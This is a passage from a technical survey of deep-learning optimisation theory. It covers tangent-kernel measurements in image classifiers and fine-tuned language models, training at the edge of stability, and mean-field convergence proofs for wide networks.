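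In 2019, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues reached 77.4 per cent test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the tangent kernel of a convolutional network. Chizat and colleagues point out that this result used a specially designed architecture that solves the conditioning problem, and no data augmentation (extra training images made by shifting or flipping the originals). The accuracy is well above the 62 per cent of the linearised VGG-11, so a good part of that network's failure came from its particular kernel. But convolutional networks still do better than their infinite-width kernels. Huang and Yau cite a gap of 5 to 6 per cent, which they think probably arises because a finite network's kernel changes during training.

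Two other linear methods, which use fixed image features instead of a tangent kernel, had already reached 82.3 and 84.2 per cent accuracy without data augmentation. The tangent kernel was therefore less accurate than existing methods that also classify these images without learning features.

St-Arnaud and colleagues summarise a large 2020 study in which tangent kernels often outperformed finite-width networks, though ordinary convolutional networks usually beat the kernels. Good accuracy from a kernel does not show that the corresponding network trains lazily, since two different methods can classify equally well. To find out whether a network trains lazily, one has to measure its kernel during training.

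### The kernel before and after training

Goldblum and colleagues calculated the tangent kernels of networks of many widths on 25 random images, before and after training on CIFAR-10. The theory predicts that the kernel changes less as a network gets wider.

The relative change in the convolutional networks' kernels grew rapidly with width, which seemed to contradict this prediction, but almost all of the change was a rescaling, in which every entry grew by the same factor. If the kernel K becomes cK, all the errors shrink c times as fast but in the same proportions as before, as they would with a higher learning rate. Goldblum and colleagues therefore also measured the correlation between the entries of the two kernels, which ignores rescaling.

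| Network | Correlation between the kernels before and after training, as width grows |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, two or four layers | Rises over most of the range, then drops at the largest widths |
| Plain convolutional | High in wide networks |
| Wide ResNet | Falls |

The drop in the widest fully connected networks may be an artefact, since those networks were difficult to train. The ResNet result is harder to reconcile with the theory, because the average weight movement stayed almost constant as width increased, whereas it shrank in the simpler networks.

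The trend in ResNets depends on having both skip connections and batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales the signals inside a network using statistics from the current batch of examples. When Goldblum and colleagues removed either one, the correlation was almost the same at every width, so it still did not rise as the theory predicts.

A high correlation is weaker evidence for laziness than a low one is against it. Suppose the kernel for two examples changes from

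[[0.505, 0.495], [0.495, 0.505]] to [[0.525, 0.475], [0.475, 0.525]].

The entries of the two matrices are perfectly correlated. But the smaller eigenvalue has risen from 0.01 to 0.05, so the slowest-shrinking part of the error now shrinks five times as fast. The plain convolutional networks may therefore have changed in ways that affect training but not the correlation. In the wide ResNets, which are closer to the networks people use, the falling correlation shows directly that the kernel changed.

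These ResNets still trained well. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that good optimisation does not fundamentally require a stable kernel, although they hope that kernel theories will eventually give guarantees for realistic networks.

### How soon the kernel settles

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tracked the kernel throughout training instead of comparing only the initial and final kernels. In their main experiments, they trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, usually for 200 passes through the data. They found similar patterns in a wide ResNet and a simple convolutional network.

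They also asked when training commits itself to a particular part of the landscape. At various points they copied a partly trained network and continued training the copies separately, with different random batches of examples. If the error stays low along the straight line between two finished copies, they lie in the same basin. Copies made at the very beginning ended up in different basins, but those made after two or three passes ended up in the same one. (A basin in this sense is a region of low error, so it is not a bad basin in the sense of the landscape theorems.)

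The kernel changed fastest in the same early period. Fort and colleagues measured its rate of change every 0.4 passes through the training data, ignoring changes in its overall scale. The rate dropped steeply while the final basin was still undetermined, then levelled off above zero. They saw the same pattern with a constant learning rate, which they tested because a falling one could also slow the kernel's change.

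To find out how the kernel had improved, they stopped ordinary training at different points, linearised the network around its weights at that point, and then trained only the linearised model.

| Ordinary training before linearisation | Result of training the linearised model |
|---|---|
| None | The performance of the initial kernel |
| 3 to 4 passes | Error lower by at least a factor of 3 |
| 30 to 90 passes (15 to 45 per cent of the run) | About the same error as 200 passes of ordinary training |

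For comparison, they continued ordinary training from the same points with a very low learning rate. When they switched to this rate during the first few passes through the data, the ordinary network ended with a lower error than the linearised model. The advantage disappeared at about the time the basin became fixed. Since it appeared even with very small steps, large steps cannot be the only reason these networks depart from their linearised models early in training.

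The experiment shows that a theory that fixes the kernel at its random start describes these networks poorly, but one that fixes it after a few dozen passes through the data may describe the rest of training fairly well. If the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is positive at that point and the kernel changes little afterwards, the usual exponential bound applies to the rest of training. Existing theorems do not establish that these conditions hold, because they calculate the eigenvalue from the statistics of random weights.

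The results also mainly concern classification error on test images. Fort and colleagues stopped each linearised run where its test error was lowest, so they did not show that linearised training brings the training loss to zero as quickly as ordinary training.

### Transformers and arithmetic

Most kernel measurements concern convolutional networks, but some cover transformers. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracks the tangent kernel of a vision transformer on ten training examples over 800 passes through the data. The difference between this kernel and a fixed reference kernel fell sharply in the first 50 passes and then stayed near zero. Plots of the kernel looked almost identical from pass 219 onwards.

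The paper presents this as evidence that the kernel stabilises quickly in practice. But the kernel changed substantially before it settled, so the result is not evidence of lazy training. It fits Fort and colleagues' picture of rapid early change followed by slower change. The measurement also used only ten examples, so it gives little information about the small eigenvalues that determine how long it takes to fit a whole dataset.

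In small arithmetic tasks, researchers can also see what the kernel learns. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, trained a network with one hidden layer to add two numbers modulo 29, using 70 per cent of the 841 possible pairs. The network fitted all the training pairs while its accuracy on the remaining pairs was still zero. Accuracy on the remaining pairs then jumped to 100 per cent between passes 75 and 100, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

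The trained network solves the task with waves such as cos(2πk(a + b)/29), for whole numbers k. Lin compared these waves with the leading eigenvectors of the tangent kernel. The first 56 eigenvectors match waves in a and b separately, even at initialisation. The next 56 match waves in a + b and a − b. Their overlap with the a + b waves was small at the start, grew fastest around the onset of grokking, and eventually reached 26.5 on a scale where 28 is a perfect match and random vectors score about 1.8.

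Lin also found that the leading eigenvectors matched the waves used by a small transformer trained on modular addition, and that they matched grammatical features in Gemma-3-270M, a pretrained language model. Lin notes that none of these models is in the lazy regime.

In the first example, the kernel changed fastest after the network had fitted its training set. Lazy training might therefore account for the fitting, and feature learning only for the later success on new pairs. Kumar and co-workers proposed a similar explanation of grokking. If they were right, the kernel programme could still explain the fall in the training loss.

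*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) gives evidence against this division. In its experiments, the hidden representations were already developing before grokking began. It also cites earlier measurements by Zheng and co-workers in which the tangent kernel changed noticeably during that period. The kernel does not stay fixed while the network fits its training data, though it may change more slowly before grokking than during it.

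### Fine-tuning language models

The case for the kernel view is stronger in fine-tuning, perhaps because κ in Chizat and colleagues' criterion is proportional to the initial error. A pretrained model whose initial outputs are nearly right has little error to correct, so its derivative may barely change while it learns the new task.

*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) describes the work of Malladi and co-workers, who extended the kernel theory from random to pretrained starting weights. They proved that fine-tuning can follow a fixed kernel if the task comes with a suitable prompt. A prompt turns the task into text for the model to complete, for example by adding "It was" to the end of a film review and comparing the probabilities of "great" and "terrible". The prompt had to make sense for fine-tuning to show kernel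 behaviour. This fits the criterion, because a sensible prompt gives the pretrained model a better first guess. However, their experiments also showed that fine-tuning is not always close to linear.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues therefore make fine-tuning lazier with a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², on the distance from the pretrained weights θ₀. Let E be the size of the initial error and ℓ the largest rate at which the outputs can change with the weights. For the squared loss, the weights move at most

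2ℓE(1 − e^(−λt))/λ

by time t. Without the penalty, the bound is 2ℓEt, which grows without limit. At t = 100, for example, the limit is 200ℓE without a penalty and about 20ℓE with λ = 0.1.

Their bound on the difference between the fine-tuned and linearised models' outputs still grows in proportion to t, so it is informative only for a limited time. A stronger penalty also leaves the model less room to learn, and their results worsened when λ was very large. They consider a moderate penalty realistic because most fine-tuning methods already keep a model close to its pretrained weights. But because the experiment adds the penalty, it shows that fine-tuning can be lazy without establishing that ordinary fine-tuning is.

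Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, measured how far the weights of the language model LLaMA-3-8B moved during ordinary fine-tuning. The average movement stayed below 0.011 in every group of weights, which they take as support for the kernel approximation. Small movements alone are weak evidence, because a function's slope can change greatly over a short distance. The slope of sin(1000w), for example, goes from 1,000 to −1,000 as w moves from 0 to 0.00314. The approximation depends on the size of the movement relative to the model's curvature, as in the definition of κ.

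Language models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and fine-tuning normally sends gradients through all of them. Kowsher and Chen also used the kernel analysis to predict that a small selection of tokens should be enough, and that the last tokens should be the most useful in models that process text from left to right. In nearly all their tests, training through a small selection worked at least as well as training through the full sequence.

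This is more persuasive than the small weight movements, but it does not test laziness directly. The last tokens in such a model have access to more of the text than earlier ones, so one could expect them to be useful without any kernel theory. Kowsher and Chen treat their analysis as a guide to design rather than an exact description of fine-tuning.

Their measurements also suggest why a nearly fixed kernel might be good enough after pretraining. They calculated a separate kernel for each token position in three language models. The sum of a kernel's eigenvalues was only 1.5 to 5.2 times its largest eigenvalue. With 1,000 examples, the average eigenvalue would then be at most about half a per cent of the largest. This is the kind of poor conditioning that held back the linearised image classifiers, so fine-tuning with a fixed kernel can be fast only if most of the error lies in the few directions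 with large eigenvalues. Pretraining may have shaped the kernel so that it does, but a theory of fine-tuning does not explain how.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

Even if fine-tuning is lazy, its loss landscape can be non-convex. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, keeps each pretrained weight matrix W fixed, replaces it in the network with W + BA, and trains only the two thin matrices B and A. If the model's output changes exactly linearly with BA, the squared loss is convex in the product BA but not jointly convex in B and A, just as in a linear network with one hidden layer. When B and A are single numbers v and w, for example, the loss can be (vw − 1)².

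The landscape programme's central question therefore arises again within the kernel regime: does splitting the change into two factors create bad local minima? The theorems on linear networks do not apply directly, because in those networks each example constrains the product matrix through its action on an input vector. Here, each example constrains a different weighted sum of the entries of BA, with weights given by the pretrained model's gradient.

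Rahimi Afzal and colleagues cite a study that assumes the kernel regime to analyse the loss landscape of fine-tuning, but they object that it doesn't determine when fine-tuning enters that regime. Such a result needs kernel theory to justify the linear approximation before landscape theory can rule out bad minima. Malladi and co-workers supplied one step by bounding the difference between the kernels of LoRA and full fine-tuning.

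### Can a lazy network learn features?

Theorists often describe lazy training as training without feature learning. Halverson calls the infinite-width kernel a beautiful and tractable toy, but objects that the hidden representations stay close to their initial values, and concludes that this "cannot be the crux of deep learning."

St-Arnaud and colleagues think the contrast between lazy training and feature learning may be too simple. They prove that in the kernel regime, the activations of the last hidden layer change during training, as does the similarity between two examples measured by these activations. They also point out that kernel regression performs well on many tasks and can stand in for networks too large to train.

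Both sides can be right, because they measure change differently. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons with activations of about 1, and training changes each activation by 0.01. The vector of changes has length 1, and the vector of activations has length about 100. With a million neurons that each change by 0.001, the vector of changes still has length 1, but the vector of activations has length about 1,000. The same total change is therefore a smaller fraction of the activations in a larger layer.

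Under the usual scaling, the tangent kernel is an average over neurons, so it depends on this fraction. This kind of feature learning is therefore compatible with the kernel theorems, but it cannot explain why the kernel of the wide ResNets changed more as the networks grew.

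## Do the theories hold at practical learning rates?

Most guarantees from both approaches assume gradient flow, or steps small enough that the loss falls at each one. At ordinary learning rates, full-batch gradient descent usually violates this assumption and still trains the network. Theorists can explain why such training does not diverge, and in small networks they can predict its path closely. Proofs that it reaches a low loss cover only much simpler models.

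### The largest stable step

The one-weight loss ½sx² has curvature s everywhere and its minimum at 0. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η replaces x with (1 − ηs)x. The error shrinks if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which for positive s means s is below 2/η.

With η = 0.1 the threshold is 20. At s = 19 each step multiplies the error by −0.9, so after 50 steps about half a per cent of it is left. At s = 21 the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the error is 117 times its original size. In both cases x jumps from one side of the minimum to the other at every step.

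On a quadratic loss with many weights, gradient descent behaves like this separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, therefore decides whether training is stable. For other smooth losses, convergence proofs rely on a similar bound. If the sharpness never exceeds ℓ, one step changes the loss from F to at most

F − η(1 − ηℓ/2)‖∇F‖².

The loss is then certain to fall whenever η is below 2/ℓ and the gradient is not zero.

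### Training at the edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness during full-batch training, in which every step uses all the examples. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of 200 units, on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, so its threshold was 200. The sharpness rose to 200, and the weights then began to oscillate with growing amplitude along the direction of greatest curvature. After about 215 more steps, the loss jumped.

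On a quadratic loss, training would have diverged from there. Instead, the loss soon began falling again, fluctuating over short periods but decreasing over long ones, while the sharpness stayed at or just above the threshold. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability, and the rise in sharpness that leads to it progressive sharpening.

They found the same behaviour in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks, each trained with both the squared loss and cross-entropy. It also appeared in a transformer trained on text, in deep linear networks, and in ResNet and VGG classifiers trained on all of CIFAR-10. With cross-entropy, the sharpness often dropped near the end, because this loss flattens as the network separates the classes by a wider margin.

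The learning rate sets the level at which the sharpness stops rising. Cutting η from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run made the sharpness start rising again immediately, and it kept rising until training was back at the edge of stability.

Smaller steps would avoid the edge of stability, but training would take much longer. In a numerical approximation of gradient flow on a VGG network with batch normalisation, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. A learning rate would have to be below 0.0009 to be stable throughout, and training to 99 per cent accuracy would then take at least 16,622 steps, whereas it took 329 with η = 0.16.

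It is less clear why the sharpness rises. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) treats progressive sharpening as a property of the model that appears only if the sharpness would settle above its initial value and the learning rate is small enough to let it rise.

### What the edge breaks

Theorems about bad minima and bad basins do not depend on step size, so they remain true at the edge of stability. The escape theorems needed to apply them to training rely on an assumption that can fail there. Lee and colleagues' proof requires every step to be an invertible map. On the quadratic above, a step with s = 1/η sends every starting point to 0, so it is not invertible, and a network whose sharpness climbs to 2/η has already passed 1/η.

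Large steps also make some global minima unreachable in practice. In the two-weight network with loss (vw − 1)², the sharpness at a global minimum is 2(v² + w²), which is 4 at (1, 1) but about 32 at (4, ¼). With η = 0.1, gradient descent that starts very close to (4, ¼) will almost always move away from it, even though the loss there is zero. A proof that all local minima are global does not show whether any of them is flat enough for the chosen learning rate.

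The kernel programme's assumption of a nearly constant kernel fails at practical learning rates. For the squared loss, the sharpness of the linearised model is the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel, so it can rise only if the kernel changes. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments this eigenvalue did rise, even late in cross-entropy training, when the sharpness was falling. They also point out that in Allen-Zhu and colleagues' analysis the loss decreases at every step, which does not happen at the edge of stability. The PL* condition alone cannot fix the argument, because a large gradient guarantees a lower loss only if the step does not overshoot.

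In very wide networks under the kernel scaling, a learning rate that is stable at the start can remain stable, because the Hessian changes less during training as the width goes to infinity. Cohen and colleagues tested this with gradient flow on networks with two hidden layers and widths from 32 to 1,024. The ratio of the highest sharpness to the initial sharpness fell towards 1 as the networks widened. The ratio was larger for deeper networks and bigger datasets, so a width that keeps a shallow network on a small dataset away from the edge of stability may not be enough for a deeper network or a bigger dataset.

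### Large first steps

A linear model would diverge at a learning rate above 2/s₀, where s₀ is the initial value of the kernel's largest eigenvalue. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) notes that wide but finite networks can still converge at such rates.

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, explain this with a linear network that has one hidden layer of m units. For a single example with input 1 and target 0, its output is f = v·u/√m, its loss is f²/2, and its tangent kernel is the single number s = (‖v‖² + ‖u‖²)/m. One step of gradient descent changes them exactly as follows:

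f ← (1 − ηs + η²f²/m)f,

s ← s − (ηf²/m)(4 − ηs).

If the width m is infinite, the terms divided by m disappear, so the kernel stays constant and the output grows forever when ηs is above 2. At finite width, a growing output eventually makes those terms large enough to matter.

With m = 1,000, η = 1.5, and initial values f = 1 and s = 2, the output goes through −2.0, 4.0, −7.8, 14.1 and −19.2. This raises the loss from 0.5 to about 185, while s falls only to 1.52. The next step cuts the output to 8.6 and s to 0.56. Since s is now below 2/η (about 1.33), the output shrinks to zero, and s ends near 0.12. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect, because training moves from a sharp region to a flatter one. It occurs for learning rates between 2/s₀ and 4/s₀. Above 4/s₀, the factor 4 − ηs is negative from the start, so the kernel grows along with the output and training diverges.

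The escape takes a number of steps proportional to log m, so it happens quickly even in wide networks. The escape does not contradict the infinite-width theorems, in which the training time is held fixed as the width grows.

Lewkowycz and colleagues tested these predictions on wide non-linear networks with the squared loss, including a fully connected network for handwritten digits and a wide ResNet for CIFAR-10. The change in behaviour occurred close to 2/s₀, as predicted, and the initial jump in the loss lasted fewer than ten steps. The predicted maximum learning rate was too low for ReLU networks, which trained at rates up to about 12/s₀, three times the prediction.

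The kernel approximation can recover after the escape. Linearising a wide ReLU network after ten steps produced a model that matched the real network's accuracy for learning rates up to about 4/s₀. But these results concern the beginning of training and do not explain why a network that starts with low sharpness can remain at the edge of stability for thousands of steps.

### Self-stabilisation

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, found a feedback that limits the sharpness for as long as training stays at the edge. Suppose the weights oscillate around a point θ̄ along the direction of greatest curvature, u, and are currently at θ̄ + xu. If S is the sharpness, the gradient there is approximately

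∇F(θ̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S.

The middle term changes sign with x and drives the oscillation. The last term depends on x², so it has the same direction on both sides of the valley. A gradient descent step therefore also moves the weights towards lower sharpness, and this effect is stronger when the oscillation is wider. The last term comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which a quadratic approximation leaves out.

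Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In the simplest case the two quantities change at each step according to

x ← −(1 + ηy)x,

y ← y + η(α − βx²/2),

where α = −∇F·∇S measures how strongly descent on the loss raises the sharpness, and β = ‖∇S‖². When y is positive, the oscillation grows. Once x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall, and when it drops below 2/η the oscillation dies down. The sharpness can then rise again and the cycle repeats.

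The theory predicts that gradient descent stays near the path of another method that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. Damian and colleagues prove this for on the order of 1/(η√α) steps, assuming that progressive sharpening continues along that path and that only one eigenvalue has reached the threshold.

Damian and colleagues' equations closely predicted the loss, the sharpness and the distance from the constrained path in small fully connected and convolutional networks and in a two-layer transformer. Some runs, particularly those with the logistic loss, required a more general version of the equations. Training became much more erratic once several eigenvalues reached the threshold, a case that is common in practice but that the theorem does not cover. Damian and colleagues acknowledge that their result applies to a limited number of steps and so does not establish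 convergence.

### Central flows

One can avoid following every oscillation by describing only the average path. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, replace x² with its average over time, σ². At the edge, with one eigenvalue at the threshold, the averaged weights then follow

dθ/dt = −η(∇F + ½σ²∇S).

Keeping the sharpness at 2/η requires σ² = 2α/β, the same balance that appears in the self-stabilisation equations. This removes the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness. Cohen and colleagues extend the equation to any number of eigenvalues at the threshold. Below the threshold, the equation reduces to gradient flow.

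The central flow predicts the path of the weights, the size of the oscillations and the smoothed loss curve. With one eigenvalue at the threshold, the smoothed loss should exceed the loss on the flow by σ²/η, because the weights oscillate between the sides of the valley while the flow follows the valley floor.

Cohen and colleagues compared these predictions with full-batch training in six architectures, including a ResNet, a vision transformer and a text-style transformer, on part of CIFAR-10 and on a sorting task. The central flow generally stayed close to the real weights, while gradient flow drifted away after training reached the edge of stability. They derived and tested a similar flow for RMSProp, which is roughly Adam without momentum. The predictions were less accurate at very large learning rates and for networks with ReLUs, and somewhat less accurate with cross-entropy than with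 the squared loss. The derivation is informal and does not cover random batches or momentum.

The loss along a central flow never rises, so it gives a steady measure of progress even when the actual loss fluctuates. But it need not go to zero, because the flow can stop where the direction of steepest descent is also the direction in which the sharpness rises fastest. The flow removes that direction from the gradient, and at such a point nothing remains. PL* does not rule this out, because it puts a lower bound on the size of the full gradient, not on the part left after the removal.

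### Random batches, Adam and language models

Random batches change the threshold. In their 2021 experiments, Cohen and colleagues found that smaller batches led to lower sharpness, which did not always settle at a fixed value. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) credits Andreyev and Beneventano with identifying a more suitable quantity, batch sharpness, which measures the curvature along the gradients of random batches. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) extends their result to stochastic gradient descent with momentum. In its tests, the loss jumped after a change of settings that made training slightly less stable, but not after a stabilising change.

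Because Adam scales its steps by the size of recent gradients, the relevant sharpness is that of the loss after the same rescaling. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the full-batch threshold as

(2/η) × (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁),

where β₁ controls the momentum. At the common setting of 0.9, this is 38/η. The ordinary sharpness can continue to rise while the rescaled one stays at its threshold.

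In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models with 43 million to 787 million parameters trained at the edge of stability when using a variant of Adam. At each of more than 3,000 checkpoints (saved states) from over 100 runs, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation corrected for negative curvature and simulated training at several learning rates. The simulation often became unstable just above the learning rate in use, which means the model was at the edge.

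The edge of stability disappeared when the batches were small enough or the learning rate had fallen far enough. Training could also adapt to large steps only up to a point. At a peak learning rate of 0.04, the largest stable rate in the simulations was on average only a tenth of the rate actually used, and the final loss was worse than at moderate rates.

Cai and colleagues also found negative curvature throughout training, but after the opening phase its magnitude was less than a tenth of the largest positive curvature. This is consistent with the argument for using PL* rather than convexity to describe the loss landscape.

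Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, reached a different conclusion about small batches. They trained a 150-million-parameter transformer and found that it trained at an edge of stability for every batch size they tried. With small batches, the instability came mainly from noise. They argue that Cai and colleagues could not distinguish this instability from the ordinary kind because Cai's group varied the learning rate but not the batch size. The two groups also used different quadratic approximations, so their tests are not directly comparable.

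Meterez and colleagues then tested the linearised model at practical learning rates. At ten points in training, they linearised the network around its current weights and trained the linearised model for another tenth of the run, with the same optimiser and schedule. They put the resulting weights back into the real network. The table shows how long the network's loss with these weights matched its loss under ordinary training. A match means that the predicted fall in the loss was within 10 per cent of the true fall. The longest possible match is a tenth of the run.

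| Batch size | Linearised after 10% of training | After 50% | After 70% | After 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% of the run | 1.0% | 4.5% | 10.0% |
| 64 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 10.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.3% | 2.3% | 7.7% | 10.0% |

The learning rate fell during these runs, which would favour the later linearisations, but the pattern was similar with a constant rate. A fixed kernel can therefore describe the last part of language-model training at practical learning rates, but it barely describes the early part, when much of the loss disappears.

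### Proofs of convergence at the edge

The measurements on language models detect instability but do not guarantee that training will reach a low loss. Existing guarantees are for simpler problems. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function and proves that gradient descent from a large region of starting points ends where the sharpness is close to 2/η. Damian and colleagues cite a proof by Chen and Bruna that gradient descent reaches a global minimum despite instability in some two-dimensional problems and in a teacher–student setting with one neuron.

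*Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) shows that a deep linear classifier's loss can converge to its global minimum after a catapult, under conditions on how well the classes separate. It leaves open whether this holds for non-linear networks or training with random batches. Work on such proofs continues, and *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) cites another 2026 paper, *Product-stability*, on provable convergence at the edge of stability. A proof based on self-stabilisation for a practical network would have to show that training can keep the sharpness near 2/η without getting stuck at a high loss.

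## Can convergence be proved when the features change?

Theorists have proved that some networks reach a global minimum while their features change, but mainly for infinitely wide networks and networks without activation functions. For non-linear networks of realistic width, the theorems for gradient descent either do not guarantee zero loss or do not establish whether the features change.

### Neurons as a moving cloud

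Consider a network with one hidden layer of m neurons whose output is the average of their contributions,

f(x) = (1/m) Σₖ φ(θₖ; x).

Here θₖ contains the weights of neuron k. For a ReLU neuron, φ(θ; x) could be a·ReLU(w·x + b), with θ = (a, w, b). The kernel theorems divide the sum by √m instead of m, which determines how far the neurons move. When the sum is divided by m, the output is an average, so a typical neuron must change its contribution by about 1 to change the output by 1, however many neurons there are. Dividing by √m reduces the required change per neuron to about 1/√m.

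With the factor 1/√m, training becomes lazy as m grows. Chizat and colleagues show that 1/m is the critical scaling, where their criterion no longer guarantees lazy training.

The order of the neurons does not affect the output, so the distribution ρ of their weights describes the network completely. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, write the squared loss as

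R(ρ) = E[y²] + 2∫V(θ)ρ(dθ) + ∬U(θ, θ′)ρ(dθ)ρ(dθ′),

where V(θ) = −E[yφ(θ; x)], U(θ, θ′) = E[φ(θ; x)φ(θ′; x)] and E is the average over the data. The V term lowers the loss when a neuron's contribution correlates with the target, and the U term raises it when neurons duplicate one another.

Each neuron's gradient contains a factor 1/m, so its learning rate has to grow in proportion to m. As the width grows and the steps shrink, the distribution then follows a deterministic motion called the mean-field limit. Each neuron moves downhill on the potential

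Ψ(θ; ρ) = V(θ) + ∫U(θ, θ′)ρ(dθ′),

which depends on the other neurons only through ρ.

The loss R is a convex function of ρ, so if ρ* is a better distribution than ρ, replacing a small fraction of ρ with ρ* lowers the loss. Training can still get stuck, because this replacement would require neurons to jump, and they can only move continuously. For example, if all the neurons start with the same weights, they receive the same gradient and stay identical, so a network of any width remains equivalent to a single neuron.

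### Neurons in every direction

*On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) proved that the neurons can't get trapped in this way if they start out spread widely enough. With sigmoid neurons, all the output weights can start at zero if the input weights and biases cover the whole space. With ReLU neurons, the starting weights must cover every direction, both for neurons that add to the output and for neurons that subtract from it. If the loss is convex in the network's output and the flow converges, it converges to a global minimum. The theorem also requires a technical smoothness condition, and the ReLU version trains variables whose signed squares are the weights, because the ReLU's kink would otherwise leave the flow undefined.

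To see why a wide spread helps, suppose ρ is stationary but not optimal. Then Ψ is negative at some θ, which means that adding a neuron there would lower the loss. Doubling all the weights of a ReLU neuron, including its output weight, multiplies its contribution by four, so Ψ(rθ) = r²Ψ(θ). If Ψ equals −c at distance 1 from the origin in some direction, a neuron at distance r in that direction moves outwards at the speed

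dr/dt = 2cr,

so its weights grow exponentially. Only a lack of neurons in such directions could prevent this. But a continuous motion can stretch and bend a sphere of neurons without tearing a hole in it, so some neurons are always there to grow. The flow therefore can't settle at a bad stationary distribution.

The theorem is about the path that gradient flow takes. Chizat and Bach note that the loss still has many local minima in the space of distributions, but that their flows avoid them. The theorem is therefore compatible with the bad minimum that Zimmermann and colleagues found in teacher–student networks of every width.

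The theorem gives no usable bound on the width or training time needed. No finite set of neurons covers every direction, so the starting condition can hold only in the limit of infinite width. The theorem also assumes that the flow converges, without bounding how long this takes.

In Chizat and Bach's experiments on several synthetic problems, gradient descent needed only slightly more neurons than the simplest solution did. When they trained ReLU networks on labels from a network with four neurons, training failed with 5 neurons but succeeded with 10 and with 100. Placing the neurons on a fixed grid and training only their output weights would make the problem convex, but it would take exponentially many neurons.

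### Adding noise

Mei and colleagues give bounds for finite width. They study stochastic gradient descent that never reuses an example, so their loss is an average over all possible inputs rather than the training loss. If each neuron has D weights and the steps are small enough, the network's loss up to time T differs from the mean-field prediction by at most about

e^(CT) · √((D + log m)/m),

where C is a constant. For a short time T, the width only has to be much larger than D and doesn't depend on the number of examples. However, the bound grows exponentially with T.

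To prove global convergence, Mei and colleagues add random noise to every step and penalise large weights. The noise spreads the neurons through weight space, so they don't need to cover every direction at the start. If φ is smooth and bounded and the noise is weak enough, the network comes close to the lowest possible penalised loss. The time T this takes does not depend on the width but, judging from the proof, it can grow exponentially with D. The required width grows exponentially with T. If D is 10 and every constant is 1, T is about 22,000 and the required width has more than 9,500 digits.

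Without noise, they have convergence proofs only for particular problems. One such problem is distinguishing two Gaussian clouds with the same centre but different spreads. If the input dimension is large enough, training needs a number of examples proportional to that dimension, whatever the network's width.

Training on this problem sometimes failed when the activation was replaced with one that dips before it rises. A network with 800 neurons ended at a low or a high loss depending on the scale of its initial weights. The mean-field equation predicted both outcomes, so a very wide layer does not guarantee success from every reasonable start.

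### Maximal update scaling

Deep networks need a different scaling. If every layer averaged its inputs using random weights of size 1, the terms would mostly cancel and the signal would shrink by a factor of about √m at each layer. In 2020, Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced the maximal update parameterisation as an alternative. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes the method's central idea as keeping the activations, gradients and updates in every layer at a constant size as the width grows.

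The scaling relies on the difference between random and aligned sums. A hidden unit adds up m weighted signals. At the start, the weights are random, so the sum grows like √m, and weights of about 1/√m keep it near 1. Training changes the weights in alignment with the signals, so the effects add up in proportion to m, and a change of about 1/m in each weight changes the sum by about 1.

With m = 10,000, for example, each weight starts at about 0.01 and changes by about 0.0001, a change of only one per cent. But the unit's input changes by about as much as its original size.

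The table shows how these quantities depend on the width, ignoring constants and counting any scaling factor as part of the weight.

| Quantity | Kernel scaling | Maximal update scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Initial size of a hidden weight | 1/√m | 1/√m |
| Change in a hidden weight during training | 1/m^(3/2) | 1/m |
| Change in a hidden unit's input | 1/√m | 1 |
| Size of the network's initial output | 1 | 1/√m |

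This scaling lets developers choose settings on a narrow network and transfer them to a wide one. With a common variant of Adam, developers who make the network ten times wider divide both the learning rate and the initial variance of the hidden weights by ten. According to Lavie and colleagues, a width of about 500 is often enough for the narrow network. The transferred settings are not always the best, and their success in practice does not prove that training converges.

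In 2025, Zixiang Chen, Greg Yang and two co-workers studied infinitely wide networks of any depth that use this scaling. They proved that, with suitable activations, stochastic gradient descent moves the features far from their initial values but keeps them linearly independent. Any point to which training converges is therefore a global minimum. This is the full-rank argument applied to the outputs of the last hidden layer.

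The result covers both the loss landscape and the path training takes through it, because proving it requires showing that training preserves this independence. Like Chizat and Bach's theorem, it assumes that training converges and does not give a finite width that would be enough.

### General architectures at finite width

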